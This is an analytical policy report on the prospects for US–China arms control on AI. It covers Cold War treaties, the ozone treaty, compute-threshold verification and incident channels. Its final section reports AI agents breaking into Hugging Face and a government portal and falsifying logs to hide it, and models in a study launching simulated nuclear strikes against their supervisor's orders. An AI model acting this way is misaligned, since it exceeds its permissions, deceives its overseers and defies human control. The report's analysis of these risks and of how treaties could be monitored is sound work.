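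Talks that never happen are hard to count, and governments may avoid talks for reasons unrelated to the weapon. Weisiger (2024) points out in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that a government that seems eager to negotiate may encourage its rival to demand political concessions in return.

For most weapons, nobody proposed an agreement, but in some cases there is a record of a proposal being refused. The Soviet Union submitted draft treaties on space weapons to the United Nations in 1981 and 1983, and the United States declined to negotiate on either.

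If there were another ten valuable weapons on which the superpowers never opened talks, counting them would lower the success rate for valuable weapons from 5 in 10 to 5 in 20, or 25%. But governments rarely bother to negotiate about trivial weapons either, and ten missing cases there would lower the rate for low-value weapons from 4 in 4 to 4 in 14, or about 29%. The advantage of low value would then almost disappear. The true numbers of missing cases are unknown, so the success rates above are weak evidence even for the modest claim that low value helps.

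### Did political relations decide?

Gray's explanation depends on relations between the two governments and requires no information about the weapons. Between 1987 and 1993, Washington and Moscow signed the INF Treaty, the conventional forces treaty, START I and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which set the deepest limits either had accepted. Another four agreements in the table date from the détente of 1971–72. Two short periods of better relations therefore produced eight of the twelve agreements.

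This is strong evidence that relations matter, but the four later treaties are closer to one piece of evidence than four, because Gorbachev's change of policy contributed to all of them. That change also made inspections acceptable and lowered the value Moscow placed on its weapons.

Comparing talks about the same weapon at different times does not isolate the effect of military value, because both monitoring and superpower relations improved between each failure and the later agreement. The superpowers failed to limit long-range missiles in 1964 but succeeded in 1972. They failed on intermediate-range (INF) missiles in 1983 but succeeded in 1987, and failed on chemical weapons in 1980 but succeeded in 1993.

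The state of US-Soviet relations cannot explain why one negotiation succeeds while another fails at the same time. The last round of anti-satellite talks ended in Vienna on 15 June 1979 without a treaty. Three days later, Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in the same city. Supporters of the low-value argument could argue that SALT II required little of either side.

Some agreements also came at tense moments. The superpowers signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty ten months after the Cuban missile crisis. In *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, Egel and Vaynman (2021) give the INF Treaty as another example and add that Soviet violations of SALT II and the ABM Treaty did not prevent later agreements.

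Vaynman (2026) argues in *Enemies in Agreement* that political upheaval inside a rival state can make agreement more likely, even when relations are bad. Suppose a government is 90% sure that its rival would want to cheat, so it refuses any deal. A new leader or a scandal on the other side might lower that estimate to 60%. The government still expects bad faith, but the chance of a real bargain may now be worth the risk if inspections are strict. A government that used to trust its rival's restraint may instead respond to upheaval by seeking a written agreement with light monitoring to replace an informal understanding.

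Vaynman's main example is the INF Treaty. In September 1987, three months before the signing, Reagan's advisers met him in a Miami hotel and argued about whether the new Soviet leaders intended to cooperate. She thinks this uncertainty probably helped, because the Americans had previously been fairly sure that Soviet leaders did not intend to cooperate.

Vaynman's claim that upheaval makes agreement more likely explains the timing of the INF Treaty well, but not why the two governments could agree on some weapons and not others. Upheaval also often fails to produce an agreement. The deaths of Brezhnev in 1982 and Andropov in 1984 brought new Soviet leaders but no treaty. These cases don't refute the claim, which is only about likelihood and which Vaynman tests statistically on about 225 agreements since 1713.

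Another dataset, covering 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021, offers some support for the importance of politics. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly 40% of these agreements had no oversight at all. It counted 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. If verification depended only on monitoring technology, new verified agreements would not be expected to stop while satellites were improving. SIPRI observed in a study of verification that détente can turn into confrontation almost overnight, whereas technical problems stay solved once they have been solved. However, governments may have needed fewer new treaties while the old ones were still in force.

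The analysis by Wan and colleagues, a short post from a two-day research sprint at Uppsala University, uses loose categories. It defines verification as checks by an independent body, but its examples include SALT and the INF Treaty, which the superpowers monitored themselves. It also does not measure military value, so it cannot show whether the agreements without oversight mostly covered weapons of little value, as the combined rule predicts.

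## The case that AI is too valuable for rivals to limit

The rule that best fits the Cold War record is that rivals can agree to limit a weapon if both consider it marginal or if they can safely monitor the limits. Pessimists argue that AI meets neither condition, because it matters too much to armies and economies and because a government could easily hide what it was doing with AI.

### An industry rather than a weapon

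Dodge and Hochberg see AI as a general industrial capability and consider it a category error to treat it as a class of weapons that negotiators can count and cap. Countries compete in AI through computing power, chip factories, energy and skilled people, and a treaty limiting AI would have to restrict some of these.

They add that the same model can serve civilian and military ends. It might write a legal brief, draft a phishing campaign and help design a protein on the same day, and an inspector who counted the equipment would find no change. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, AI is hard to distinguish and highly integrated, as cyber weapons are.

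Dodge and Hochberg also think that no great power can do without its own cutting-edge AI, so they read China's proposals for international AI rules as an attempt to slow the leader. They expect American law to hold American companies to a treaty while the Communist Party makes sure that Chinese companies ignore it. But even if neither side cheats, the weaker side may or may not gain from a limit, depending on its terms. In 1964 the Soviet Union had good reason to refuse a missile freeze that would have kept it behind. A freeze on AI at present levels would preserve the American lead in the same way, while a higher ceiling would give China time to catch up.

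According to a note at the end of their article, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section on the state of play in AI, using ideas from a conversation between Claude and one of the authors. That section contains the points about industrial capability and dual use, as well as the claim that AI is essential to great powers, which also appears in the introduction. Claude's role doesn't make the arguments weaker, but many of the facts in the section are second-hand.

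### Three claims about value and one about monitoring

The pessimists' case combines several claims that bear on a bargain in different ways. In the formula for the Baruch Plan, B is the gain if both sides keep an agreement, V the loss if only the rival cheats, and p the chance that it does. A limit on AI has a further cost, C, the economic growth that a country gives up by complying, whether or not its rival does. The government should then sign only when:

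p < (B − C) / (B + V)

| Claim | Concerns | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| AI adds much to a state's power | Value | Raises V |
| A lead may become decisive | Value | Raises V, and lowers B for a side that expects to win |
| Restraint costs growth as well as arms | Value | Raises C |
| Cheating is hard to see | Monitoring | Raises p |

Suppose B and V are both 9. If restraint did not reduce growth, the government could tolerate a 50% chance that its rival would cheat. If C is 6, it can tolerate only about a 17% chance. If C is 9 or more, it should refuse even if it is certain its rival would comply. Better monitoring could therefore make restraint acceptable when V is high, as it did for some nuclear weapons, but not when C is high enough.

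### What AI adds to armies

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, ordered the American armed forces to become "AI-first". His strategy for the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Defense Department, set up seven projects. One is to develop AI agents to help manage battles, from planning campaigns to striking targets. Another gives three million military and civilian staff access to leading American models. Hegseth wants the military to use the newest models within 30 days of their public release, so a limit on commercial AI would soon limit the American military too. He also wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning that models may not reliably do what people intend.

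In September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command for drones and robots. It was the first new command since Space Command in 2019, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

China's armed forces have similar ambitions, which they call "intelligentization". *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 public requests for bids on AI-related work that the Chinese military issued in 2023 and 2024. One was for a system to control more than 80 airborne craft at once, at distances of over 200 miles. Many others were for ways to find American ships and submarines. The military also hopes AI will help make up for weaknesses it sees in its officers.

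The number of requests is a poor measure of how much China depends on AI. The count includes requests for virtual reality equipment and smart manufacturing. Most of the requests that Probasco and her colleagues examined closely had small budgets and deadlines of a few months, which suggests they were experiments. The researchers found no request for a major weapons system, but they had no access to classified projects, which are probably the important ones.

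Recent wars provide more direct evidence. Drones account for an estimated 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine. Ferguson (2026) reports in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* that Ukraine hit 180,000 Russian military targets in May 2026 and relies heavily on AI to find targets in satellite images and in video from drones and hacked cameras. He also blames America's failure in its war with Iran partly on a lack of AI-enabled drones. Ferguson is a technology investor who discloses stakes in many AI companies.

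These figures mostly measure what drones can do, and human pilots still fly many of them. The software on a cheap drone is also far smaller than a frontier model, so its success is weak evidence of what an army would lose if governments limited only the largest models. Ferguson expects this to change as data centres take over control of very large drone forces.

The evidence on hacking does concern frontier models. Dodge and Hochberg cite two disclosures by Anthropic. In November 2025 the company reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool to do 80–90% of the work in an espionage campaign that breached roughly four of about thirty targets. In April 2026 it reported that a new model, Mythos Preview, had found thousands of unknown flaws, one of them 27 years old, across every major operating system and browser.

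Dodge and Hochberg infer that one company can now produce more offensive cyber capability than a state. Anthropic's figures do not establish that, because finding a flaw is only part of an attack and defenders can use the same model to find and fix flaws. But governments that read such reports are unlikely to consider frontier AI marginal.

### Could a lead become decisive?

Another missile adds little to an arsenal that can already destroy the other side. AI might be different if it could do much of the research needed to improve itself. A small lead could then grow, and the leader might learn to find its rival's submarines or disable its command networks before the rival caught up. This would end mutual vulnerability. The Chinese requests for undersea sensors are evidence of interest in such a capability, but they don't show that it can be built.

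President Trump talks as if a lead in AI will be decisive. In September 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) quoted him as saying "whoever wins AI wins". Later that month he said there would be a winner and a loser and probably no second place, according to Mint's *Trump's AI game plan*.

A government that believes this may refuse a treaty that would leave the two sides level. Suppose it thinks it has a 70% chance of winning the race, and values winning at +10, losing at −10 and a stalemate at 0. Racing is then worth 4 to it on average, so it should reject a treaty that guarantees a stalemate. Its rival should want the treaty if it accepts the same odds. If racing also carries a 5% chance of a disaster worth −100 to both, the average falls to about −1, and the first government should want the treaty too.

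On 26 September, Trump told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes", a few hours before CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported a modest agreement on handling AI incidents. *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) quotes his explanation: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He also compared warnings about AI with what he calls hoaxes, such as climate change. His refusal therefore depends on thinking that AI is not very dangerous as well as very valuable, and a serious accident might change his mind about the danger.

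The evidence that a lead in AI will last is weak. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model, reportedly trained for under $6 million, that could do many of the tasks of the best American systems. Dodge and Hochberg think DeepSeek almost certainly trained it on the output of Western models. DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025) describes a Pentagon finding that China was catching up in generative AI, and Ferguson thinks China is near parity. If rivals can copy advances this quickly, no one is likely to win outright. Copying might become too slow to keep up if AI began to improve itself very fast, but nobody has seen that happen, and governments have to decide without knowing whether it will.

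### Talks without signatures

The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, published before a meeting between Trump and Xi, recommends that the United States talk to China about AI but sign no limits on it. The paper says a treaty can hurt the countries that keep to it in two ways. Another member may leave openly, as Japan left the naval treaties in the 1930s, while its rivals' fleets are still designed around the old limits. Or it may stay in and cheat, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. The paper argues that limits on AI would be vulnerable to both because AI has no equivalent of a warship's tonnage. A model's size is a poor guide to what it can do, and permitted research looks the same as forbidden research.

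The naval example does not support the point about monitoring, because battleships were easy to see and Japan gave the two years' notice that the treaty required. The biological example is more relevant, but the risk is greater with AI. Washington lost little when Moscow cheated because it thought biological weapons were nearly useless, whereas it would lose far more if it stopped developing AI and Beijing secretly continued.

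The institute favours regular contact and crisis channels, modelled on the Cold War hotline. Probasco and colleagues take a similar view of military AI, arguing that binding commitments are unlikely but talks might produce shared norms. The November understanding between Trump and Xi that humans should stay involved in military decisions fits this advice because it appears in no written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

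Ferguson doubts that inspections could make a formal treaty safe. Governments can conceal or falsify software and training data, and each power is already trying to break into the other's AI systems while protecting its own. An inspector would be well placed to help with such a break-in. The transparency–security trade-off is severe here because copying a model's files gives a spy the capability itself, which seeing a missile does not.

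Dodge and Hochberg argue that computing power, trained models and engineering talent are not "amenable to inspections or ceilings". Yet they want the United States and its allies to deny China advanced chips, cloud access to them, and the tools to make them. Washington would have to know where the chips go to do that. If it could track them well enough to keep them from China, it could presumably learn something about how many China had.

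Dodge and Hochberg concede that the present controls leak. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained restricted chips, and Reuters found at least eleven Chinese entities trying to rent such chips through cloud services. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), the Pentagon judged that smugglers had probably supplied American chips to Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Huawei. They could reply that export controls are useful if they merely slow China down, while a treaty is useful only if China complies. But by the standard Schelling and Halperin's generation adopted, a treaty, too, needs to catch only the violations large enough to matter. How much hidden computing power would matter is unsettled and depends on whether a small lead can become decisive.

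### The price in growth

A government that gave up a missile could spend the money on something else. A government that limits AI may give up income instead.

Investors expect AI to earn a great deal of money. Hegseth's strategy relies on "hundreds of billions" of dollars of private investment in American AI, and in January 2025 Trump announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan for data centres, though Dodge and Hochberg say that spending has lagged well behind. When DeepSeek's cheap model alarmed investors that month, the chipmaker Nvidia lost about $589 billion of its market value in a day. Trump expects AI to be "bigger than the industrial revolution". These expectations may prove wrong, but governments will negotiate on the basis of what they expect.

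At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" (Hürriyet Daily News, *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'*, 2026). He told Fox News afterwards that he would accept reasonable rules, but not ones that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). If he meant both remarks, he objects partly to the economic cost and might accept a limit that cost little.

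### What the ozone treaty cost

The closest Cold War precedent for giving up a valuable civilian technology is the Montreal Protocol of September 1987. Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, aerosols and foam, and to clean circuit boards, but the chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. Members agreed to freeze consumption of the main CFCs at 1986 levels starting in 1989 and to halve it by 1998. The United States signed at once, and the Soviet Union signed that December, three weeks after the INF Treaty.

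Substitutes kept down the cost of giving up CFCs. DuPont, the largest producer, earned only about 2% of its revenue from CFCs and could hope to sell the replacements. In March 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

The treaty also let countries that might have refused its limits delay meeting them. Developing countries that used few CFCs had ten extra years to comply. The Soviet Union could finish the factories in its current five-year plan and add their output to its 1986 level. After members agreed to end CFC production in industrial countries by 1996, they made exceptions for essential uses such as asthma inhalers. Armed forces could keep using halons, related chemicals that put out fires in tanks and aircraft, because the treaty restricted new production but not the use of existing stocks.

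In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits of more than $3 trillion, mostly from preventing deaths from skin cancer. It estimated benefits of over $1 trillion even if the United States acted alone. In the formula, C was much smaller than B, and V was also small because a rival that kept making CFCs would gain little more than cheap refrigerants.

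The ozone treaty is weak evidence that rivals will give up something of great economic value. CFCs were useful but added little value over their substitutes, much as biological weapons added little for a country with nuclear ones. Compliance suffered when the cost was higher. Russia, in economic collapse, missed the 1996 deadline and stopped making CFCs only in 2000, after foreign donors had paid to close its plants.

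Monitoring was also easier than it would be for AI, because CFCs end up in the air, where anyone can measure them, while a secretly trained AI model leaves no trace there. In 2018 scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned CFC, and a year later they traced much of it to eastern China.

### Whether AI has an equivalent

Older or smaller models are the closest thing to a substitute for frontier AI. If governments restricted only models above some capability level, companies could keep the income from everything below it, and DeepSeek's success suggests that cheaper models can do a great deal. But unlike the refrigerants that replaced CFCs, which cool food just as well, a weaker model may be of little use against a stronger one. Dodge and Hochberg argue that the best counter to a sophisticated AI is a more sophisticated one. Their argument is weaker against a limit that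 binds both sides, since neither would face a better model, but only if each can tell that the other is complying.

Delaying limits for some countries would be harder to arrange for AI than it was for CFCs. A few more years of CFCs from poorer countries did limited damage to the ozone layer, but ten extra years of unrestricted AI development could put China in the lead, and Washington would be unlikely to agree to that. Exemptions would also be difficult, because if the same model can serve a hospital and an army, an exemption for either use could allow the other.

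Paying countries to join may be a more promising parallel. In 1990 the richer members of the Montreal Protocol created a fund to cover poorer countries' costs, and China joined the treaty the next year. Access to American chips could be a similar incentive. Ferguson mentions a proposal to lift export controls in return for an AI safety treaty with China, though he thinks it unwise. Dodge and Hochberg would presumably see such a deal as giving away the main American advantage.

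The cost of giving up CFCs also depended on research into substitutes. DuPont had abandoned most of its work on them by the early 1980s and resumed it in 1986, when limits began to look likely. AI companies that expected a cap on the computation used to train a model would likewise have a reason to learn to train equally capable models with less. That would make the cap easier to accept, but it would also let anyone who cheated do more with the chips they had hidden.

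## The case that rivals can still agree on parts of AI

Great powers are very unlikely to give up AI as a whole, but they might limit particular uses. Scharre and Lamberth compare AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine. They write that a promise of "no AI" would be like late nineteenth-century governments promising "no industrialization". It would have been unclear whether such a promise covered a civilian railway that might one day carry troops. But governments of that era did negotiate limits on several products of industry, including exploding bullets, gas shells, submarines and bombing from the air.

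Some of these limits lasted, and others collapsed in wartime. The rules on submarines and bombing failed because they allowed attacks on some targets but not others, which proved impractical in war. Outright bans on clearly defined weapons did better. Scharre and Lamberth do not blame dual use for the failures, since everyone knew what a submarine was and governments could have limited submarines without restricting civilian engines.

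Dividing AI into parts does not answer the low-value argument, though. Governments banned exploding bullets, which armies could give up with little loss, but the same governments set no limits on machine guns. An agreement on one part of AI is evidence against the low-value argument only if that part matters to the governments that give it up.

### Keeping people in command of weapons

At a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. It was a political statement, with no procedure for checking compliance.

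Neither leader gave up much, because a president who lets software launch nuclear weapons loses control of his most important decision. Automatic retaliation might appeal to a government that expects a surprise attack to kill its leaders first. The Soviet Union built a system for that situation in the 1980s, but by most accounts even that system left the last step to officers in a bunker.

The statement also left both sides free to use AI at every step before the decision. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe American plans to connect nuclear command and communications to a wider network, in which AI would analyse incoming information so that commanders can decide faster. A president with ten minutes to act on a computer's assessment would still formally be in control, but outsiders could not tell how much of the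 judgement was his own.

Trump and Xi's understanding in Shenzhen two years later is broader but just as hard to check. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions of it from the same interview with Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary. In one, humans would take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, which would restrict many drones and missile defences. In the other, neither side would launch a "major military operation" without human involvement, which would restrict almost nothing that armies plan to do. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. Bessent said it had "nothing to do with competition". If so, the understanding is the kind of agreement that the low-value argument allows.

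Autonomous weapons are a harder case. Once activated, such a weapon selects targets from sensor data and attacks them without further approval, so the operator may not know exactly what it will hit, or when. Armies want this ability partly because an enemy can jam the radio link to a remotely piloted drone. The ability is also difficult to monitor, because the only difference between a drone that needs a person to approve each strike and one that doesn't might be its software. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) notes that public information does not always show how much people were involved in particular attacks.

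Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. They held a review conference in Geneva in November 2026. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Diplomats told the Greek news site InfoCom that Russia's procedural objections led to the cancellation of some formal sessions.

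The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. A group of government experts now has two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. In a UN General Assembly committee in October, 163 states had backed a resolution calling for negotiations.

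Both conditions that helped Cold War agreements are missing here, since some of the strongest military powers value the weapons and nobody has a good way to check compliance with a limit. The slow progress is therefore unsurprising. Supporters could leave the convention and write a treaty among themselves, but Scharre and Lamberth, citing Crootof, doubt that a ban counts as a success if the countries that make or use the weapon stay out. They also find that an agreement's legal status has had little to do with whether states kept it. If that is right, the dispute in Geneva over binding rules matters less than whether the main military powers want any restraint.

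### Keeping dangerous abilities from others

The United States and China could also keep their own AI and cooperate to deny its most dangerous abilities to everyone else, as the superpowers did with nuclear weapons in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The obvious candidates for such controls are models that could help a terrorist group make a biological weapon or break into the computers that run a power grid.

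Each government would have to impose rules on its own companies, which might have to test models for such abilities, refuse certain requests and hold back models that fail. This would probably burden China more, because companies such as DeepSeek release models that anyone can download and alter.

Publicly released models would be fairly easy to monitor, because each government could download or query the other country's models and test them without inspectors. Such tests would not reveal a secret state programme that used AI to design germ weapons. A promise not to run one would add little, since the Biological Weapons Convention already forbids developing the weapons by any method, and the Soviet Union showed that a government could easily break that ban in secret.

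In an article for CEPA, a research institute in Washington, James Lewis considers two possible agreements on AI and biological weapons and thinks both are premature. The first is a political commitment by the American, Chinese and Russian presidents not to use AI to develop advanced biological weapons, but he doubts that they are interested. The second would set performance thresholds, as the Missile Technology Control Regime, an export control arrangement, does for the range and payload of missiles. He does not think anyone understands AI well enough yet to choose thresholds that would last. He would rather amend existing weapons agreements.

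His doubt about thresholds seems well founded. A missile's range is a physical quantity, but a model's usefulness to a would-be poisoner depends on what that person already knows and what other tools they have. His doubt about the presidents looks weaker after September 2026. Bessent has said that the new American-Chinese talks could cover the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. According to China's account of the September summit, reported by Stan (2026) in *‘Always under human control’*, Xi told Trump that the two countries can jointly prevent the misuse of AI. The two governments have put the subject on an agenda but have not yet made any commitments.

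### Warning one another about incidents

The two governments have made more progress on a channel for warnings. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the statements that each published after the summit. Washington's statement calls AI "super intelligence", but both describe plans for a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and a channel for incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the dialogue was to meet by November. According to the Chinese commerce ministry, in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), officials had already talked about AI once that month, during trade negotiations.

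The announcement did not specify when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would tell the other, as InfoCom noted at the time. In November Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, that details of the channel were still to come.

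VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports specialists' views on what the channel might do. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gives the example of an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during research from deliberate attacks, and says both leaders should hear quickly about anything affecting nuclear command systems.

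Triolo points out that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The Incidents at Sea Agreement was different because it dealt with collisions that both navies had witnessed. When an AI agent misbehaves inside a company's network, the company's own government may not hear of it.

A government that warns its rival of an accident gives up some secrecy. A report that an agent escaped from a test, for example, reveals roughly what the agent can do and how good the company's security is. Triolo thinks the channel will last only if both sides can protect such information. The channel needs little monitoring, though, because an accident that stays in one country matters less to the other, and one that crosses the border will probably be noticed there, along with the failure to warn. The harder problem is that a government could describe a deliberate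 attack as an accident.

Fujimoto and Benz recommend measures like these, which reduce risk through openness rather than limits, because they suspect it is too early for arms control on AI. Inspectors could check nuclear treaties with physical measurements that experts on both sides accepted, but nobody has an equivalent way to show in advance that an AI system will not cause harm. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said that the September results may be close to the most that present relations allow. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The two presidents still reached their understanding, which suggests that agreements requiring little of either side can coexist with intense competition.

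### Declared training runs

Limits on frontier AI itself would require much more of both sides. Most proposals would limit training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains this as a second-best choice. Banning dangerous AI directly would be better, but people don't understand the dangers well enough to define which AI is dangerous. Compute is easier to work with because the most capable models need a great deal of it and large data centres are hard to hide. The amount these models need has doubled about every six months for a decade, according to the UN's *verification of frontier ai* (2025).

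Daley describes a modest version. The United States and China would agree on a quantity of computation. Neither would allow a training run above it unless the developer had declared the run in advance and submitted to monitoring. It would work roughly as follows:

1. National law would make AI companies, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters keep records that they could not secretly alter.
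2. A technical secretariat run by both countries would receive narrowly defined reports of how the operators had used their chips.
3. The secretariat would compare these reports with inventories of chips and other evidence, and could ask for access to a site if something did not fit.
4. The two governments would have settled beforehand what counted as a serious breach and what would follow.

Under this agreement, a country could train any model it liked but could not train the largest ones in secret. Daley calls this a bargain over warning. It would spare each side a surprise, and perhaps a panicked and expensive effort to catch up.

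*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further. This draft treaty would require developers to get approval for training runs above one threshold and would ban runs above a higher one. An international body could also order a pause if monitoring revealed worrying behaviour.

The choice of threshold largely determines how much a country gives up and how hard cheating is to detect. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which would prohibit training above a set number of arithmetic operations. These limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷, a thousandfold difference. The table shows what a cheat would need for a hidden 100-day run of each size. The figures are based on each chip performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a plausible rate for Nvidia's H100, which is no longer the newest chip.

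| Prohibited above | Chips needed for a 100-day run of that size |
|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | About 290 |
| 10²⁵ operations | About 2,900 |
| 10²⁷ operations | About 290,000 |

A government could hide 290 chips in an ordinary building, while 290,000 would use as much power as a city. A high threshold is therefore much easier to monitor, but it leaves more AI development unrestricted. The superpowers faced a similar choice over missiles and agreed to high limits.

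Even a well-chosen threshold would go out of date. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, the threshold is 10²⁵, and better methods cut the computation needed by two-thirds each year. In a little over two years, anyone could train the same model without declaring it. Daley accepts this and adds that a model can also gain abilities after training if it is given more computation for reasoning when it answers. Scharre and Lamberth found that limits set in advance on a new technology work better when they refer to a weapon's purpose than when they refer to technical details that may change. A compute threshold is such a detail, so the two governments would have to keep renegotiating it.

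Cheating could take several forms. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) distinguishes undeclared work in a declared cluster from work in an undeclared cluster. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) warns that close monitoring of large data centres would encourage cheats to spread a training run across many small ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes another method, in which a developer trains a model above the threshold, never releases it, and uses it to teach a smaller model that stays within the limit. The paper also rates about 19 monitoring and enforcement tools. It finds that most of those best suited to a treaty still need research or are speculative, while those that governments could use now are of limited use for a treaty.

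Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, looked for lessons in 33 arms control treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. They recommend continuous monitoring of electricity use, chip exports and cloud services, with inspections when something looks wrong. Unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, because states have rarely been willing to accuse a country that has a powerful protector. They also see limits to the comparison, because the 1997 inspection procedures for chemical weapons still largely work, while AI changes so fast that its inspectors would need new procedures every year or two. Good inspectors would also be expensive, since AI companies may pay the same people several times as much.

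These plans all come from researchers. Trump's opposition to "globalist" regulation makes such an agreement unlikely soon, though he has said he and Xi want "moderate regulations for safety purposes", according to Frudd.

### Better monitoring can be better spying

Daley mainly worries that better monitoring technology could make an agreement harder to reach. To check that a run stayed below the threshold, the secretariat might need to know how many chips a cluster has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The same facts would help a rival judge how quickly the monitored country could mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do secret work. AI worsens this transparency–security trade-off because the rival can use AI to analyse whatever it learns.

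A rival might learn how often a laboratory starts new experiments from even a series of dull reports, especially if it combined them with satellite images, job advertisements and electricity records. The inspected country also has to consider what its rival could extract from stored records with better software in five years. At Votkinsk, by contrast, a scanner measured the stages of a missile inside its canister, and later analysts could have learned little more from the images.

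Daley expects a vicious circle. A government that fears spying releases less data, which makes the other side less certain that the government is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement use this uncertainty to demand closer inspection, which increases the fear of spying.

Daley's remedy, which he calls filterability, is a monitoring system that would separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected country verify what the monitors had collected and kept. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* offers some help by arguing that a list of a country's data centres is less useful to rivals than a description of the work done in them. Researchers have also reduced the leakage of secrets in six limited verification tasks. Daley admits that it is conjecture whether this would work against a great power's intelligence service. He wants the two countries' specialists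 to start joint tests before their governments take up positions. Scientists did similar work on nuclear test monitoring, but it took twenty years.

Daley's circle is plausible but not inevitable. The trade-off eased during the INF talks once American agencies decided which secrets mattered and narrowed their demands. His proposal also requires less certainty than a ban would. If the aim is only to avoid surprise, monitors can miss small training runs as long as they notice large ones before the developer finishes and copies the model.

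### When an AI's makers cannot control it

Although this report has so far treated AI as valuable to whoever has it, the most capable systems may not be if their makers cannot make them behave as intended. A general has little use for a weapon that may pick its own targets, and a government would lose more than it gained from an AI that turned against it.

Suppose being the only country with a new kind of AI is worth A, being the only one without it costs A, and being level is worth 0. Each country's programme also carries a risk of losing control, with an expected cost of D to both countries. Without an agreement, both go ahead. Military value, measured with the rival's programme held fixed, is then A − D. In the terms of the Baruch Plan formula, the gain from a mutual halt (B) is 2D, since both risks disappear. The loss if only the rival cheats (V) is A − D. With A at 5, the numbers come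 out like this:

| Expected cost of losing control (D) | Value of own programme, and loss if only the rival cheats (A − D) | Gain from a mutual halt (2D) | Chance of cheating a government can tolerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | None |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | Up to 33% |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | Up to 57% |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Any |

The risk of losing control helps an agreement by lowering the value of the AI and raising the value of a mutual halt. A treaty is most useful in the middle rows of the table, because in the last row a country could stop alone and lose nothing. The numbers in the table are invented. An agreement depends on what governments believe D to be.

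Several incidents in 2026 gave them reason to think it is above zero. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, and Veja reports that OpenAI's agents also got into several American government sites. Fujimoto and Benz cite older experiments in which language models escalated simulated crises unpredictably. In one study, some launched nuclear strikes in defiance of their supervisor's orders.

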